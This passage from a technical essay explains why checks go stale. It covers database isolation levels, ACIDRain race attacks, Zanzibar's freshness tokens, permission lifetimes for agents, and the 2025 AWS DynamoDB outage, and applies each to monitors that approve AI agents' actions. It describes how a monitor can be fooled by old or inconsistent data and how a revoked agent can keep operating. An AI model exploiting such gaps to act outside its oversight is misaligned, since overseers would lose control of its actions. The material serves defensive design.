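where T₃ commits before anything else in the cycle. This is the "dangerous structure", and the transaction in the middle is the pivot. T₁ and T₃ may be the same transaction, as they are with the two doctors. In the bank example, the report read X before the withdrawal changed it, and the withdrawal read Y before the deposit changed it, so the structure is

report → withdrawal → deposit.

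If a transaction reads an old version of an item because a newer one is too recent for its snapshot, the database can detect the dependency immediately. If the read comes before the write, the database needs a record of the read. PostgreSQL records it with a marker, which it calls a lock even though it never makes other transactions wait. When another transaction writes the item, the database finds the marker. Markers can also cover ranges of an index, so the database can detect a new row that an earlier search would have found. The database must keep a transaction's markers after the transaction ends, until every transaction that overlapped with it has finished.

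In Cahill and colleagues' design, each transaction has two flags, one for an incoming dependency and one for an outgoing one. If a transaction has both flags set, it is called the pivot, and the database aborts one of the transactions involved. PostgreSQL keeps lists of the dependencies instead of flags, so it can also check which transaction committed first. It aborts nothing until T₃, the transaction that the pivot's outgoing dependency leads to, has committed. Then it aborts the pivot if it still can. The pivot can start again immediately, and since T₃ has finished, the same conflict can't recur.

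In the bank example, PostgreSQL aborts the withdrawal. When the withdrawal runs again, it reads 20 in Y, charges no fee and leaves X at −10, which agrees with the report. If nobody had run the report, the withdrawal would have committed on the first attempt and charged the fee. So a monitor that only reads can change which transactions succeed. In the doctors example, Bob's transaction aborts. When it runs again, it finds only one doctor on call, so Bob stays on call.

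The method sometimes aborts a transaction unnecessarily, because two dependencies in a row don't always belong to a cycle. Ports and Grittner considered tracing complete cycles, which would have avoided this, but decided against it, partly to save memory and partly because some dependencies run outside the database. For example, a person might learn from one transaction that a batch has closed and then list its receipts in another. The database has no record that the second query relies on the first, so an exact search for cycles could miss the anomaly, but the cruder test still catches it. Monitors and agents also pass facts to each other through messages that aren't recorded in any database, so some unnecessary aborts may be acceptable for them.

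In PostgreSQL's tests, serializable mode reduced performance by less than 7% compared with snapshot isolation on a transaction-processing benchmark and a web benchmark, and well under 1% of transactions failed with serialization errors.

A monitor can rely on this level only if the agent's transactions are serializable too, because the database does not apply these checks to transactions at weaker levels. The monitor must also wait for its own transaction to commit before it gives an answer. If T₂ and T₃ have both committed by the time PostgreSQL detects the structure, it can only abort T₁, which may be the monitor's transaction. In that case, what the monitor read may not be consistent with any serial order.

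A monitor that only reads can avoid that risk with a "deferrable" transaction, which waits until PostgreSQL can confirm that no transaction still running could make its snapshot misleading. Under a heavy benchmark load, the wait was usually between one and six seconds and never more than 20.

### Serializable but out of date

Serializability requires the results of transactions to match those of running them one at a time in some order, but that order need not be the one in which they actually happened. Suppose that the catalogue of backups is in a serializable database. The nightly job deletes Tuesday's entry at 02:00 and commits. At 02:04 the monitor requests the list and gets the version from 01:58, which still includes Tuesday's backup. This is serializable because the results fit an order in which the monitor's query came before the deletion. For the same reason, a serializable database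 could answer every read-only query with its contents from a year ago.

In an example from Adya, one transaction records a new price of $100 for stock x at 3:58 pm, and another records a price of $50 for stock y at 3:59. After the market closes at 4:00, a customer asks for the final prices and gets $50 for y but the old price of $99 for x. The customer has the wrong closing price for x, but the execution is serializable because its result matches running the update of y first, then the customer's query, then the update of x.

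Strict serializability adds the missing condition. If transaction A commits before transaction B starts, then A must also come before B in the order:

c(A) < s(B) ⇒ A comes before B.

Under this condition the monitor's query at 02:04 must take account of the deletion at 02:00, and the customer must get both final prices.

Snapshot isolation does not guarantee recent data either. Adya's definition allows the database to use a snapshot from before the transaction actually started. Adya therefore suggests that a database should indicate whether its snapshots follow real time. *Aurora DSQL* combines snapshot isolation with linearizability, which guarantees that once an operation has finished, later ones take account of it. Its transactions read recent data but can still produce write skew. Serializability without the real-time condition prevents write skew but allows transactions to read old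 data.

Old data is especially likely when a monitor reads from a replica, a second copy of the database that shares the load. A PostgreSQL replica receives changes from the main server but doesn't report what its own users have read, so the main server can't detect dependencies involving those reads. In 2012 PostgreSQL did not allow serializable transactions on replicas. Ports and Grittner planned to let these transactions either use a snapshot that the main server had confirmed as safe, which could be old, or wait for the next one.

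Even strict serializability does not stop the data from changing after the monitor's transaction ends. Similarly, Adya notes that under read committed, another transaction can change an item just after a program reads its latest version, so the program can't really tell that version from a slightly earlier one. The check and the change therefore have to be in the same transaction, or the change has to be conditional on the check still holding.

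### Checks that travel with the write

The traditional way to make transactions serializable is two-phase locking. A transaction locks whatever it reads or writes and, in the strict form most databases use, keeps the locks until it ends. Alice's and Bob's transactions would each lock both rows for reading, so neither could change a row until the other finished. The database would have to abort one of them to break the deadlock.

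Locks work well when transactions take milliseconds. But an agent may need several minutes to decide what to do, and a person may not approve the action until the next morning. If locks were held that long, nobody else could change anything the agent had read in the meantime.

Optimistic concurrency control avoids this by assuming that conflicts are rare. The program reads without locks and prepares its changes. When it wants to commit, the database checks whether anything it read has changed in the meantime. Let R be the set of items that a transaction read. The commit succeeds only if

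version now(x) = version read(x) for every x in R,

and the database performs this comparison and the writes as one indivisible step. Bob's transaction would fail because Alice's row, which it had read, has a newer version. It would then start again and find one doctor on call. Optimistic control is stricter than serializable snapshot isolation, since a single changed item is enough to cause an abort.

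A slow program can fail repeatedly under such a scheme. Berenson and colleagues warned that under snapshot isolation, long transactions that compete with short ones for the same items will probably abort because another transaction will have written one of those items first. They noted that locking has trouble with such transactions too. An agent that reads widely and thinks for a long time faces the same problem, so it helps to do the long thinking first and then reread only the facts that matter.

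The simplest form of optimistic control is the version check. Each item has a version number that goes up with every change, and a program that read version 7 can make its write conditional on the version still being 7. Berenson and colleagues give an example of a lost update in which two transactions both read a balance of 100. One adds 20 and writes 120, then the other adds 30 and writes 130, so the balance ends at 130 instead of 150. With a version check, the database rejects the second write, and the program has to read the new balance of 120 before it tries again.

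Comparing version numbers is safer than comparing values. Dean and Hu's attacker put the permitted file back before every check, so the checks never found a difference. A version number that only rises would show that something had changed between checks, even if the old value had returned.

A version check protects only the items it covers. If Bob's transaction checks only the version of Bob's row, which it writes, it succeeds and the write skew remains. It has to check Alice's row as well. Checking every row the transaction read may still not be enough, because a new row has no earlier version to compare. In the eight-hour limit example, both transactions could check all the existing tasks and find them unchanged. The programmer then needs a version number for the whole list, and every program that adds a task has to increase it.

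A predicate check includes the safety condition in the write itself, as in "Take Bob off call, provided that at least one other doctor is on call." Suppose a third doctor, Carol, comes on call after Bob's transaction has counted the doctors. A version check on the whole shift would reject Bob's change even though it is now safer, while a predicate check would allow it. This difference matters for agents because they are slow, and many irrelevant things change while they work. Researchers have measured the overhead of each kind of check in practice.

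The predicate check also has a weakness, because it covers only the conditions someone thought to state. Checking that a newer backup exists would not protect Monday's backup if Tuesday's were incremental and so depended on Monday's. A version check on Monday's entry might protect it, if the server updated that entry whenever another backup began to depend on Monday's.

How the database evaluates the condition also matters. Cheng, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Developer's Responsibility or Database's Responsibility?*, describe a purchase that reads the number of items in stock, checks that it is positive and then reduces it by one. A programmer can combine these steps into one command that reduces the count only if it is above zero. Because the command checks and changes the same row, the database can lock that row until both steps are done.

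The doctors' rule is harder to enforce because its condition depends on rows other than the one being written. Under snapshot isolation, the database checks "at least one other doctor is on call" against each transaction's own snapshot, so Alice's and Bob's writes both pass. Even when the condition is in the same command as the write, the database must run the command at the serializable level, lock all the rows the condition depends on, or keep the count in a single row that both transactions must change.

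### When customers exploit the gap

Many web applications used weak isolation for years without apparent harm, because they seldom had enough traffic for two conflicting requests to coincide. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) pointed out that an attacker can create the traffic. In March 2014, someone sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange, and moved coins out of accounts before the software had updated the balances. The thief took all the Bitcoins stored in the exchange, and it had to shut down.

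Warszawski and Bailis explain the fault with a short withdrawal function that reads a balance, checks that it covers the request and writes the new balance. If the account holds $100 and two requests for $99 arrive together, both can read $100 and pass the check, so $198 leaves the account. They distinguish two causes. The programmer may have put the steps in a transaction but run it at too weak an isolation level, such as read committed, or may not have put the steps in one transaction, in which case the database treats each command as separate.

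To find out how common this was, they examined 12 popular online shop programs written in four languages. They made ordinary requests to each shop and logged the commands that reached its database. The log didn't need to contain an actual conflict, so the requests could run one at a time. Their tool turned the log into a finite graph of all the ways such requests could repeat and overlap. It searched this graph for cycles, much as in Adya's definitions, but also grouped all the transactions that served the same web request. It then discarded cycles that the isolation level or the shop's own locks would prevent.

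A cycle matters only if it breaks a rule that somebody cares about. Warszawski and Bailis checked three rules: stock records must be correct, a gift card must not pay out more than its value, and customers must pay for everything they receive. They found and verified 22 flaws. In three of the programs, Magento, OpenCart and Oscar, a customer could spend the same gift card any number of times. About two million websites, more than half of all online shops, ran the affected software, whether or not anyone had attacked them. Because the search covered only three rules, the programs may well have had other flaws of this kind.

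All 22 flaws appeared at the default isolation levels of popular databases. Fekete, Liarokapis and colleagues had already noted in *Making Snapshot Isolation Serializable* (2005) that every major database product came with a default that was not serializable. But switching to the strongest level would have removed only five of the flaws. The other 17 arose because programmers had not put checks and updates in the same transaction, and fixing these flaws required substantial changes to the code.

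The problem persists. Cheng and colleagues studied 93 real concurrency bugs in database applications, and *RACEDB* (Chen, Kwon and Lee, 2025) describes conflicts between simultaneous web requests as a significant security threat.

An agent with a separate monitor can easily have the same fault as those 17. The monitor reads the database and approves a change in one transaction, and the agent makes the change in another. A stronger isolation level would make each transaction sound on its own, but the database would have no record that the second depended on what the first had read. The agent's write therefore has to include the version numbers or conditions the monitor relied on, so that the database can check them when it commits the change.

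## Google's permission store: checking against an old snapshot

A version check works when one database holds both the facts and the change, but many decisions depend on facts from several machines. Two accounts may be at different banks, and a large company may keep copies of its records on several continents. A monitor then has to combine separate readings, and the combined view may show a state that never existed.

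### Two accounts and a transfer

Suppose accounts A and B are on different machines and hold 500 each. A sends 100 to B, which leaves A with 400. Until the transfer arrives, B still holds 500 and 100 is in transit. The total is 1,000 throughout, but a monitor that reads the accounts at different moments can get a different total. If it reads A after the money has left and B before the money arrives, it gets 400 + 500 = 900. If it reads A before the transfer and B afterwards, it gets 500 + 600 = 1,100, and it might approve a payment that the accounts can't cover.

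Within a single database, a snapshot would solve this. Separate machines can't easily take one because they have no common clock for recording their states at the same instant. But they can produce a consistent cut. A cut picks one point in each machine's history and includes every event up to that point. According to *Global State*, lecture slides from the Swedish university KTH, a cut is consistent if it includes every event that happened before any event in it. Sending a message always happens before receiving it. The total of 1,100 comes from an inconsistent cut, which includes B receiving the money but not A sending it.

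The total of 900 has a different cause. A had sent the money and B had not yet received it, which is a possible state, but the monitor left out the money in transit. Kshemkalyani and Singhal (2008), in *Global State and Snapshot Recording Algorithms*, rule out both mistakes with two conditions on a recorded state. For any message m from A to B:

- If A's record shows m as sent, then m is either in transit or received, but not both.
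- If A's record does not show m as sent, then m is neither in transit nor received.

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) gives an algorithm that meets these conditions while the system keeps running. It assumes that each channel between two machines delivers messages without errors and in the order sent. Any machine can start by recording its own state. Whenever a machine records its state, it sends a special message called a marker on each outgoing channel before sending anything else on it. If a machine receives a marker before it has recorded its state, it immediately records its state and records that channel as empty. If it has already recorded its state, it records the channel as containing the messages that arrived on it after that recording and before the marker.

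In the example, B might start the algorithm while A's 100 is in transit:

1. A sends 100 to B and now holds 400.
2. B records its balance of 500 and sends a marker to A.
3. The 100 arrives. B now holds 600, but it leaves the recorded balance at 500 and notes that 100 came from A.
4. B's marker reaches A. A records 400, records the channel from B as empty, and sends a marker to B.
5. A's marker reaches B. B records that the channel from A contained 100.

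The recorded total is 400 + 500 + 100 = 1,000.

Delivering messages in the order they were sent prevents a total of 1,100. Suppose A starts the algorithm instead. It records 500, sends its marker and then sends the 100. The marker arrives first, so B records 500 before the money comes in. If the money could arrive before the marker, B might record 600.

The recorded state may still be one that the system was never in. Suppose that, after A has sent its marker and then the 100, B sends 50 to A before the marker arrives. When the marker arrives, B records 450 and sends a marker back, and A records the 50 as having been in transit. The recorded state is therefore 500 in A, 450 in B and 50 on its way to A. This adds up to 1,000, but the system was never in that state, because the 100 had left A before B sent the 50. Chandy and Lamport proved that, if unconnected events had happened in a different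 order, the system could have passed through the recorded state on its way from the state in which the algorithm began to the state in which it ended.

Chandy and Lamport designed the algorithm to detect stable properties, which stay true once they become true, such as a deadlock among a group of programs. If the recorded state has a stable property, the system still has it when the algorithm ends. "Account A holds at least 500" and "Tuesday's backup exists" are not stable. A monitor can conclude only that facts like these may have been true at some point, even if the record is consistent.

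The algorithm also works only if every message that matters travels through a channel that carries markers. When someone changes a setting and then phones a colleague about it, the order of events may matter, but no computer has a record of the call. Google's permission system had to deal with this problem.

### A removed reader and new content

*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that decides who may see or edit things in Google Drive, Calendar, Photos, YouTube and other services. In effect, Zanzibar is a monitor that hundreds of applications share. At the time, it stored more than two trillion permission records, kept full copies of them in more than 30 places around the world and handled over ten million queries per second.

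An application queries Zanzibar to check, for example, whether Bob may view a document. The answer can depend on many records, because a document may inherit its permissions from a folder, and groups of users may contain other groups. To answer quickly, Zanzibar usually reads a nearby copy of the records, which may be several seconds out of date. Pang and colleagues call the resulting danger the "new enemy" problem and give two examples.

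In one example, Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can see a folder. She then asks Charlie to move new documents into the folder, where they take on the folder's permissions. If the check reflects the move but not the earlier removal, Bob can read the new documents. The check has combined a newer fact with an older one, much like the monitor that found 1,100.

In the other example, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new text to the document. If the check uses the list from before the removal, Bob can read the new text. This can happen even when the permission records all come from one consistent snapshot, because that snapshot may be older than the text.

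The repair relies on the fact that an old list does little harm if Zanzibar applies it only to old content, which Bob could already read before the removal.

### A token for each version

Zanzibar could have used the latest snapshot for every check. Pang and colleagues decided against this because it would have required slow communication between distant data centres, and checks would have failed more often. Instead, each version of a document sets a limit on how old the permission data may be:

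1. When Charlie is about to save the new text, the application asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit the document. Zanzibar checks this against the latest snapshot. If the answer is yes, it also returns a token, called a zookie, that encodes the snapshot's time.
2. The application stores the zookie and the new text together in one indivisible write.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, the application sends the zookie with its question. Zanzibar may use any snapshot that is at least as recent as the zookie.

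If T stands for an event's timestamp, this gives

T(check) ≥ T(new text) > T(removal),

so the check takes account of Bob's removal.

In the folder example, Zanzibar reads all the records for a check from one snapshot. If the snapshot is from before the move, the documents do not yet have the folder's permissions. If it is from after the move, it also includes Bob's removal, so Bob can't read the documents in either case.

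Suppose Alice removes Bob at 10:00:00, Charlie saves the new text at 10:00:04, and Bob opens the document at 10:00:05. The nearest copy of the permission records has only reached 9:59:58, so it still lists Bob. The zookie rules out that copy, so Zanzibar has to get newer data. An hour later, any working copy will be recent enough, so the same zookie will cause no delay.

Bounded staleness is a guarantee that a view is no older than some limit. The limit is often a number of seconds, but a zookie sets it at the time of the content's last change. If nobody has edited a document for a year, its zookie allows Zanzibar to check access against a snapshot up to a year old. Zanzibar would normally use a much more recent one, but Bob might still be able to reopen the old text for a few seconds after the removal.

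The protocol relies on applications to store the zookies and send them back. Without a zookie, Zanzibar chooses a reasonably recent snapshot that it can read quickly, so new text might again be checked against an old permission list. The check on Charlie's edit also need not be in the same transaction as the save, so if Alice withdraws his right to edit between the two, the save can still go through. Applications can protect changes to the permission lists themselves more strongly, using a version check. The application reads a list together with a special "lock" record, and its change goes through only if that record has not been modified since.

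Zanzibar also caches the answers to permission checks. It labels each answer with its snapshot's timestamp so that it doesn't reuse the answer for a different snapshot. Using one label for many answers would be unsafe. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an AI-generated program that stored a separate permission decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After permissions changed, checking request A updated that number. The old decision for request B then appeared current, so the program could act on a revoked permission. The program had passed its original tests, and the fault appeared only when other tests ran the steps in a different order.

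### Timestamps that follow real time

Zookies work only if Alice's removal has an earlier timestamp than Charlie's edit, even if Alice told Charlie about the removal by phone. Clocks on different machines disagree slightly, so using local clocks could give the later event the earlier timestamp. Zanzibar avoids this by storing its records in Spanner, Google's worldwide database.

The Spanner database's clock service, TrueTime, returns an interval from "earliest" to "latest" that is guaranteed to contain the true time (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, *Spanner*, 2012). GPS receivers and atomic clocks keep this interval short. Half its width, ε, was about 4 milliseconds most of the time.

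When a transaction is ready to commit, Spanner gives it a timestamp s that is no earlier than "latest". It then withholds the changes until s has definitely passed, which takes at least 2ε on average, or about 8 milliseconds.

Let Alice's removal of Bob from the folder be transaction 1 and Charlie's move of the documents be transaction 2. Then

s₁ < commit₁ < start₂ ≤ request₂ ≤ s₂,

where request₂ is the moment when Spanner receives the request to commit transaction 2. The first inequality holds because Spanner waited until s₁ had passed. The second holds because Alice phoned Charlie only after the removal had taken effect. A transaction can't ask to commit before it starts, which gives the third. The last holds because Spanner chooses s₂ after the request arrives and makes it no earlier than the true time. The removal therefore has the earlier timestamp, although no computer knew about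 the phone call. Google calls this guarantee external consistency, and it corresponds to the real-time condition in strict serializability. Zanzibar likewise ensures that the time in a zookie is later than the timestamps of all earlier permission changes.

Timestamps also make it possible to tell whether a copy is recent enough. If a copy has received no changes for five seconds, there may have been none, or they may still be on their way. For each group of data, one copy acts as the leader and assigns the timestamps. The leader regularly announces a time and guarantees that all future changes will have later timestamps. From this, each of the other copies works out its "safe time", the latest time up to which it certainly has every change. It can answer a question about time t if

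t ≤ t(safe).

By default, the leader makes a new announcement every 8 seconds, so a copy of data that nobody is changing can be about 8 seconds behind.

### What a recent answer costs

Because of this interval, Pang and colleagues divided checks into two groups. "Safe" checks have a zookie more than ten seconds old, and a copy in the same region can usually answer them. "Recent" checks have a newer zookie and often need data from the leader in another region. The copies that vote on changes were all in the eastern and central United States, so a recent check from Asia might have to cross an ocean. Over seven days in December 2018, requests took the following times, in milliseconds:

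| Request | Half finished within | 95% finished within | 99% finished within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe check | 3.0 | 9.5 | 15.0 |
| Recent check | 2.9 | 60.0 | 76.3 |
| Change to permissions | 127.0 | 233.0 | 401.0 |

The typical safe check and the typical recent check took about the same time, probably because many recent checks still found new enough data nearby. The slowest recent checks took much longer, though, and this matters because one page of search results may need a hundred checks. If 5% of recent checks take more than 60 milliseconds, and the delays are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred takes that long is

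1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

A search page that needed recent data for every result would therefore almost always wait at least 60 milliseconds. But safe checks outnumbered recent ones by about a hundred to one.

*Expanding the CAP Tradeoff Frontier at Scale* (Audrey Cheng, 2022) describes the same approach in other large systems, which answer most requests from local data and can detect locally when that data isn't good enough. Meta's FlightTracker, for example, records each user's recent changes in a "ticket" and attaches it to the user's later queries so that the answers include those changes.

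Requests for recent data may also have to wait longer when something fails. When Pang and colleagues measured Zanzibar's availability, they allowed 5 seconds for a safe request and 15 for a recent one, because Spanner may take up to 10 seconds to choose a new leader. By this measure, Zanzibar was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years.

### When current data is out of reach

If a network failure cuts off a data centre, its copy of the permission records stops receiving changes. Zanzibar can still use that copy for checks with old zookies. In any design, a check that needs newer data must either wait or use data that is too old while the network is split. Zanzibar never uses data older than the zookie allows, so the check waits. If no answer comes, the application has to deny the user access.

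Whether old data is acceptable depends on the action. Reading an old document with an outdated permission reveals only what that person could read before, but deleting a file with an outdated permission does new damage, no matter how old the file is. This is a good reason for Zanzibar to use the latest snapshot when it checks edits. An agent's monitor could work the same way, allowing some reads based on slightly old data but delaying changes until it can reach current data.

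A freshness token also protects only against changes it takes into account. Suppose the catalogue of backups issued tokens, and the monitor attached one to its permission at 01:56. At 02:05, a copy of the catalogue from 01:57 would satisfy the token, even though the nightly job had removed Tuesday's backup at 02:00. To prevent the agent's deletion, the job would have to store a newer token where the agent's request must use it, such as in Monday's catalogue entry. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026) points out that a cryptographic fingerprint of the permission record would not be enough on its own.

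A simpler limit is a fixed time, such as accepting a permission for up to a minute after it was last confirmed. A person can't do much in a minute, but a fast agent can. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates the largest number of operations that an agent can carry out after losing its permission as

v × TTL,

where v is the agent's speed and TTL is the permission's lifetime. Parakhin suggests limiting the number of operations instead. A permission would cover n operations, after which the agent would have to renew it. A revoked agent could then carry out at most n more operations with that permission, however fast it worked. This limit holds even if the agent can't reach the permission service, because the agent can't continue without renewing.

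Parakhin simulated an agent that performed 100 operations per unit of time and had its permission withdrawn at the start. When the agent could keep using the permission until it expired after 60 units, it carried out 6,000 unauthorised operations. Sending notice of the withdrawal immediately still allowed 500, because the notice took five units to arrive. Limiting the agent to 50 operations kept the total to 50.

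These results follow from the formulas, since the simulated agent worked at a constant speed. In another simulation, with ten slower agents and permissions passed from one agent to another, the operation limit did no better than the time limit, allowing about 32 unauthorised operations on average compared with 30. Smaller limits also require more frequent renewals, so an agent with a limit of 10 must renew its permission five times as often as one with a limit of 50. As Parakhin notes, the limit applies to the number of operations and not to the harm they do, and a single operation can delete the last backup.

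Permission changes may take a long time to reach the services that depend on them, even with a store as carefully ordered as Zanzibar. Google's cloud permission system runs on top of Zanzibar. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a policy change typically takes 2 minutes to apply and may take 7 minutes or longer. Google Cloud also says that changes to group membership can take hours, and that removing someone from a group generally takes effect more slowly than adding someone. An agent making ten calls per second could make 1,200 calls in the two minutes after an administrator withdraws its access.

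## The AWS outage of October 2025: a safety check that had gone stale

A program can act on old facts simply because it is slow. On 19 October 2025, this happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and storage, and led to an outage of more than 14 hours. No AI agent was involved, and nobody attacked the system. The programs at fault belonged to a single team and all did the same job.

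The outage began in DynamoDB, a database service that many customers and many other AWS services use. To reach DynamoDB, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, which returns the numeric address of a load balancer, a machine that spreads traffic over many servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the software that keeps these DNS records current. A "planner" monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing which ones to use and each one's share of the traffic. "Enactors" then apply the plan in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three enactors run in separate data centres, so plans can still be applied if one fails.

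### How the address became empty

Before an enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates several DNS addresses in turn, and if another enactor is updating one of them, it waits and tries again.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave more detail at Amazon's re:Invent conference that December, in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each plan gets its own set of records in Route 53, and the address that customers use is a pointer to one of these sets. To change plans, an enactor redirects the pointer. Old sets stay for a while in case somebody needs to go back to them, then a clean-up deletes those much older than the plan just applied.

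With the plan numbers that Howard made up for the talk, the failure went roughly like this:

1. The slow enactor picks up plan 110, confirms that it is newer than the plan in place, and starts on the addresses.
2. It fails several times in a row to get the lock it needs for an update, and waits after each failure. Meanwhile the planner writes many newer plans.
3. The fast enactor applies plan 145 to every address and starts its clean-up.
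4. The slow enactor gets the lock and redirects DynamoDB's main regional address to plan 110.
5. The clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so much older than plan 145.

The main address now pointed to nothing. Anyone who looked it up got a valid reply, with no error message, that contained no addresses.

The slow enactor's check was correct at step 1 but out of date by step 4. The clean-up also relied on the assumption that nobody could be using a plan as old as 110. According to Howard, the team had considered that an enactor might install a slightly outdated plan, and had accepted this because a newer plan would soon follow. They had not imagined that an enactor might install a plan old enough for the clean-up to delete.

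Two outside engineers rebuilt the race condition from AWS's description. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, used the program Spin, which tries every possible order of steps. Spin found a run in which the fast enactor applies plan 4 and its clean-up deletes plans 1 and 2 but skips plan 3 because it is too recent. The slow enactor then applies plan 3, and the clean-up resumes and deletes that plan. Younas removed the fault by making the steps indivisible.

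In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, Demirbas (2025) had ChatGPT translate this model into TLA+, another language for describing such systems. The translation treated an enactor's whole job as one step, which eliminated the race. The race returned when Demirbas split the job into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Demirbas calls the root cause a classic TOCTOU flaw. Both models show that the published sequence is possible, but they leave out too much of the real system to confirm the details of Amazon's code.

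### Why the enactors could not repair it

The enactors kept running, and the next plan should soon have replaced the missing one, but a feature meant to speed up recovery prevented this. Whenever an enactor redirected the main address, it also updated a "rollback" record to point to the plan it was replacing, so that an operator could quickly return to it. Both updates were part of one Route 53 transaction, so neither could happen without the other. With the active plan gone, the rollback record had nothing to point to, and the code couldn't handle that. All three enactors ran into the same problem.

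Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that this was the real bug and that the race merely exposed it. Going by Amazon's description of the failure, accidentally deleting the active plan's records would have caused the same outage. If the enactors had been able to handle a missing plan, the race would probably have caused only a brief interruption. The objection seems right about the length of the outage, but the stale check still explains how the address became empty.

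Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that every mechanism involved was there to improve reliability, including the spare enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the transactions and the rollback record.

People had to repair the record by hand, which took a while because they had never needed to before and many of their tools relied on a working enactor. Gergely Orosz (2025) reports in *How AWS deals with a major outage* that they stopped the automation, deleted the broken pointer and created a new one to a surviving backup set.

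### From one empty record to a regional outage

The times below are Pacific Daylight Time, as in AWS's summary.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm, 19 October | DynamoDB's regional address becomes empty |
| 12:38 am, 20 October | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 1:15 am | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the DNS records |
| 2:40 am | The last customers reconnect as stored copies of the empty reply expire |
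| 5:28 am | New virtual servers begin to start again, though many requests still fail |
| 1:50 pm | EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, recovers fully |
| 2:20 pm | AWS marks the end of the event |

The responders took 50 minutes to find the source, partly because a smaller network fault had, by coincidence, started seconds before the first DynamoDB alerts. The automatic diagnosis suggested the network as the cause, and Orosz writes that the responders concentrated on it until 12:26 am. One alarm pointed directly to the actual cause, but the team was also receiving hundreds of others and took 15 minutes to sort through them.

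DynamoDB was back after less than three hours, but EC2 took much longer. Existing virtual servers kept running. To start new ones, EC2's management software needs a lease on each physical machine. A lease is a permission that expires unless the software renews it. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so the leases ran out during the night. When DynamoDB returned, so many machines were waiting that new leases timed out before the software had finished setting them up. Each failure added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this and eventually limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system.

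The load balancers' health checks then became unreliable. AWS put new virtual servers into service before their network settings had reached them, so checks sometimes failed even though the load balancer and the servers behind it were healthy. The automation took working machines out of service, put them back when the next check succeeded, and later withdrew capacity from whole data-centre zones. At 9:36 am engineers switched off the automatic withdrawal, which ended the connection errors.

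AWS's support site failed for a different reason. It could bypass its account-data system if that system didn't respond. During the outage, the system responded with invalid data, so the site locked out legitimate users.

Outside AWS, Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had trouble, and British taxpayers couldn't reach the tax authority's website, according to Orosz's *What caused the large AWS outage?* (2025).

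### What Amazon changed

AWS turned off the planner and enactors in every region, which froze the DNS records. In its summary, it promised to fix the race and add protections against incorrect plans before turning the automation back on. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, test EC2's recovery more, and better control incoming work when queues are long.

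Howard later reported that the team had a tested fix for the race by 22 October and had installed it in all regions by 28 October. To test the fix, they built their first TLA+ model of the system. The model showed that the original design was correct and that small changes made over the years had introduced the race. A model made at the start would therefore have caught the race only if somebody had kept comparing the model with the code. The team used Amazon's AI assistant, Amazon Q, to compare them. It found the differences that mattered, along with some that were only simplifications in the model.

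Amazon is also dividing DynamoDB into "cells", each with its own address and DNS management, so that one bad update can't take down a region. The team is considering sending routine plans through a slower channel. Most plans dealt with changes in capacity or traffic that could have waited, and Howard said that with fewer plans, nobody would have discovered the race. But the team has not decided, because a rarely used emergency channel might fail when needed.

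### Leases and the delayed program

Leases are a standard defence against programs that crash or disappear while they hold a permission. Gray and Cheriton (1989) introduced them in *Leases* for computers that keep local copies of files from a server. For example, a 10-second lease guarantees that nobody will change the file during that time without the holder's approval. If somebody wants to change the file and the holder doesn't answer, the server waits until the lease expires and then makes the change.

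The holder has to stop relying on the lease slightly before the server considers it over. If the server grants a term t(server), the holder can count on

t(holder) = max(0, t(server) − d − ε),

where d is the time it takes for the lease to arrive and ε allows for disagreement between the clocks. With 50 milliseconds for d and 100 for ε, a 10-second lease is good for 9.85 seconds.

The formula doesn't account for a delay between the holder's last clock check and its action taking effect. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, describes a program that gets a lease on a file, reads the file and then pauses for longer than the lease lasts. Meanwhile, another program gets the lease and changes the file. When the first program resumes, it overwrites the new version with its old one. Such a pause can happen because some programming languages stop a program to free up memory, occasionally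 for minutes.

Checking the lease again just before the write would still leave a gap, as a second check did in the backup example. The message may also arrive late, and Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds. The lease relies on its holder to stop when it expires, which the holder won't do if it doesn't know it is late.

The October outage would probably not have happened if each plan had come with a lease of a few minutes and the enactors had checked it before every attempt to update an address. The slow enactor was delayed by repeated waits between attempts, so it would have found the lease expired and dropped plan 110. Repeating the check for a newer plan before each attempt would probably have worked too. Neither approach would have helped if the enactor had paused between its last check and the update.

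### Fencing tokens and what they must count

To deal with late writes, the system that receives them has to do the checking. A fencing token is a number that the lock service increases each time a program acquires the lock. The program includes its token k in every write, and the receiving system remembers the highest token K it has accepted. It accepts the write only if

k ≥ K.

In Kleppmann's example, the paused program has token 33 and the program that takes over has token 34. The storage server accepts the write with 34 and later rejects the one with 33, however long the delay. Unlike a lease, this check doesn't rely on assumptions about clocks or pauses.

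Google's lock service had a similar mechanism by 2006. Burrows (2006), in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, explains that a program can attach to its requests a "sequencer", which describes the lock and includes such a number. The receiving server is expected to reject a request whose sequencer is no longer valid. A Chubby lock doesn't block access by itself, so a server that ignores sequencers gets no protection from late requests. Even teams that know the field well can miss this problem. Medworth (2025), in *Leader Election*, illustrates fencing with a serious outage of a Google service whose engineers had thought they were doing everything right.

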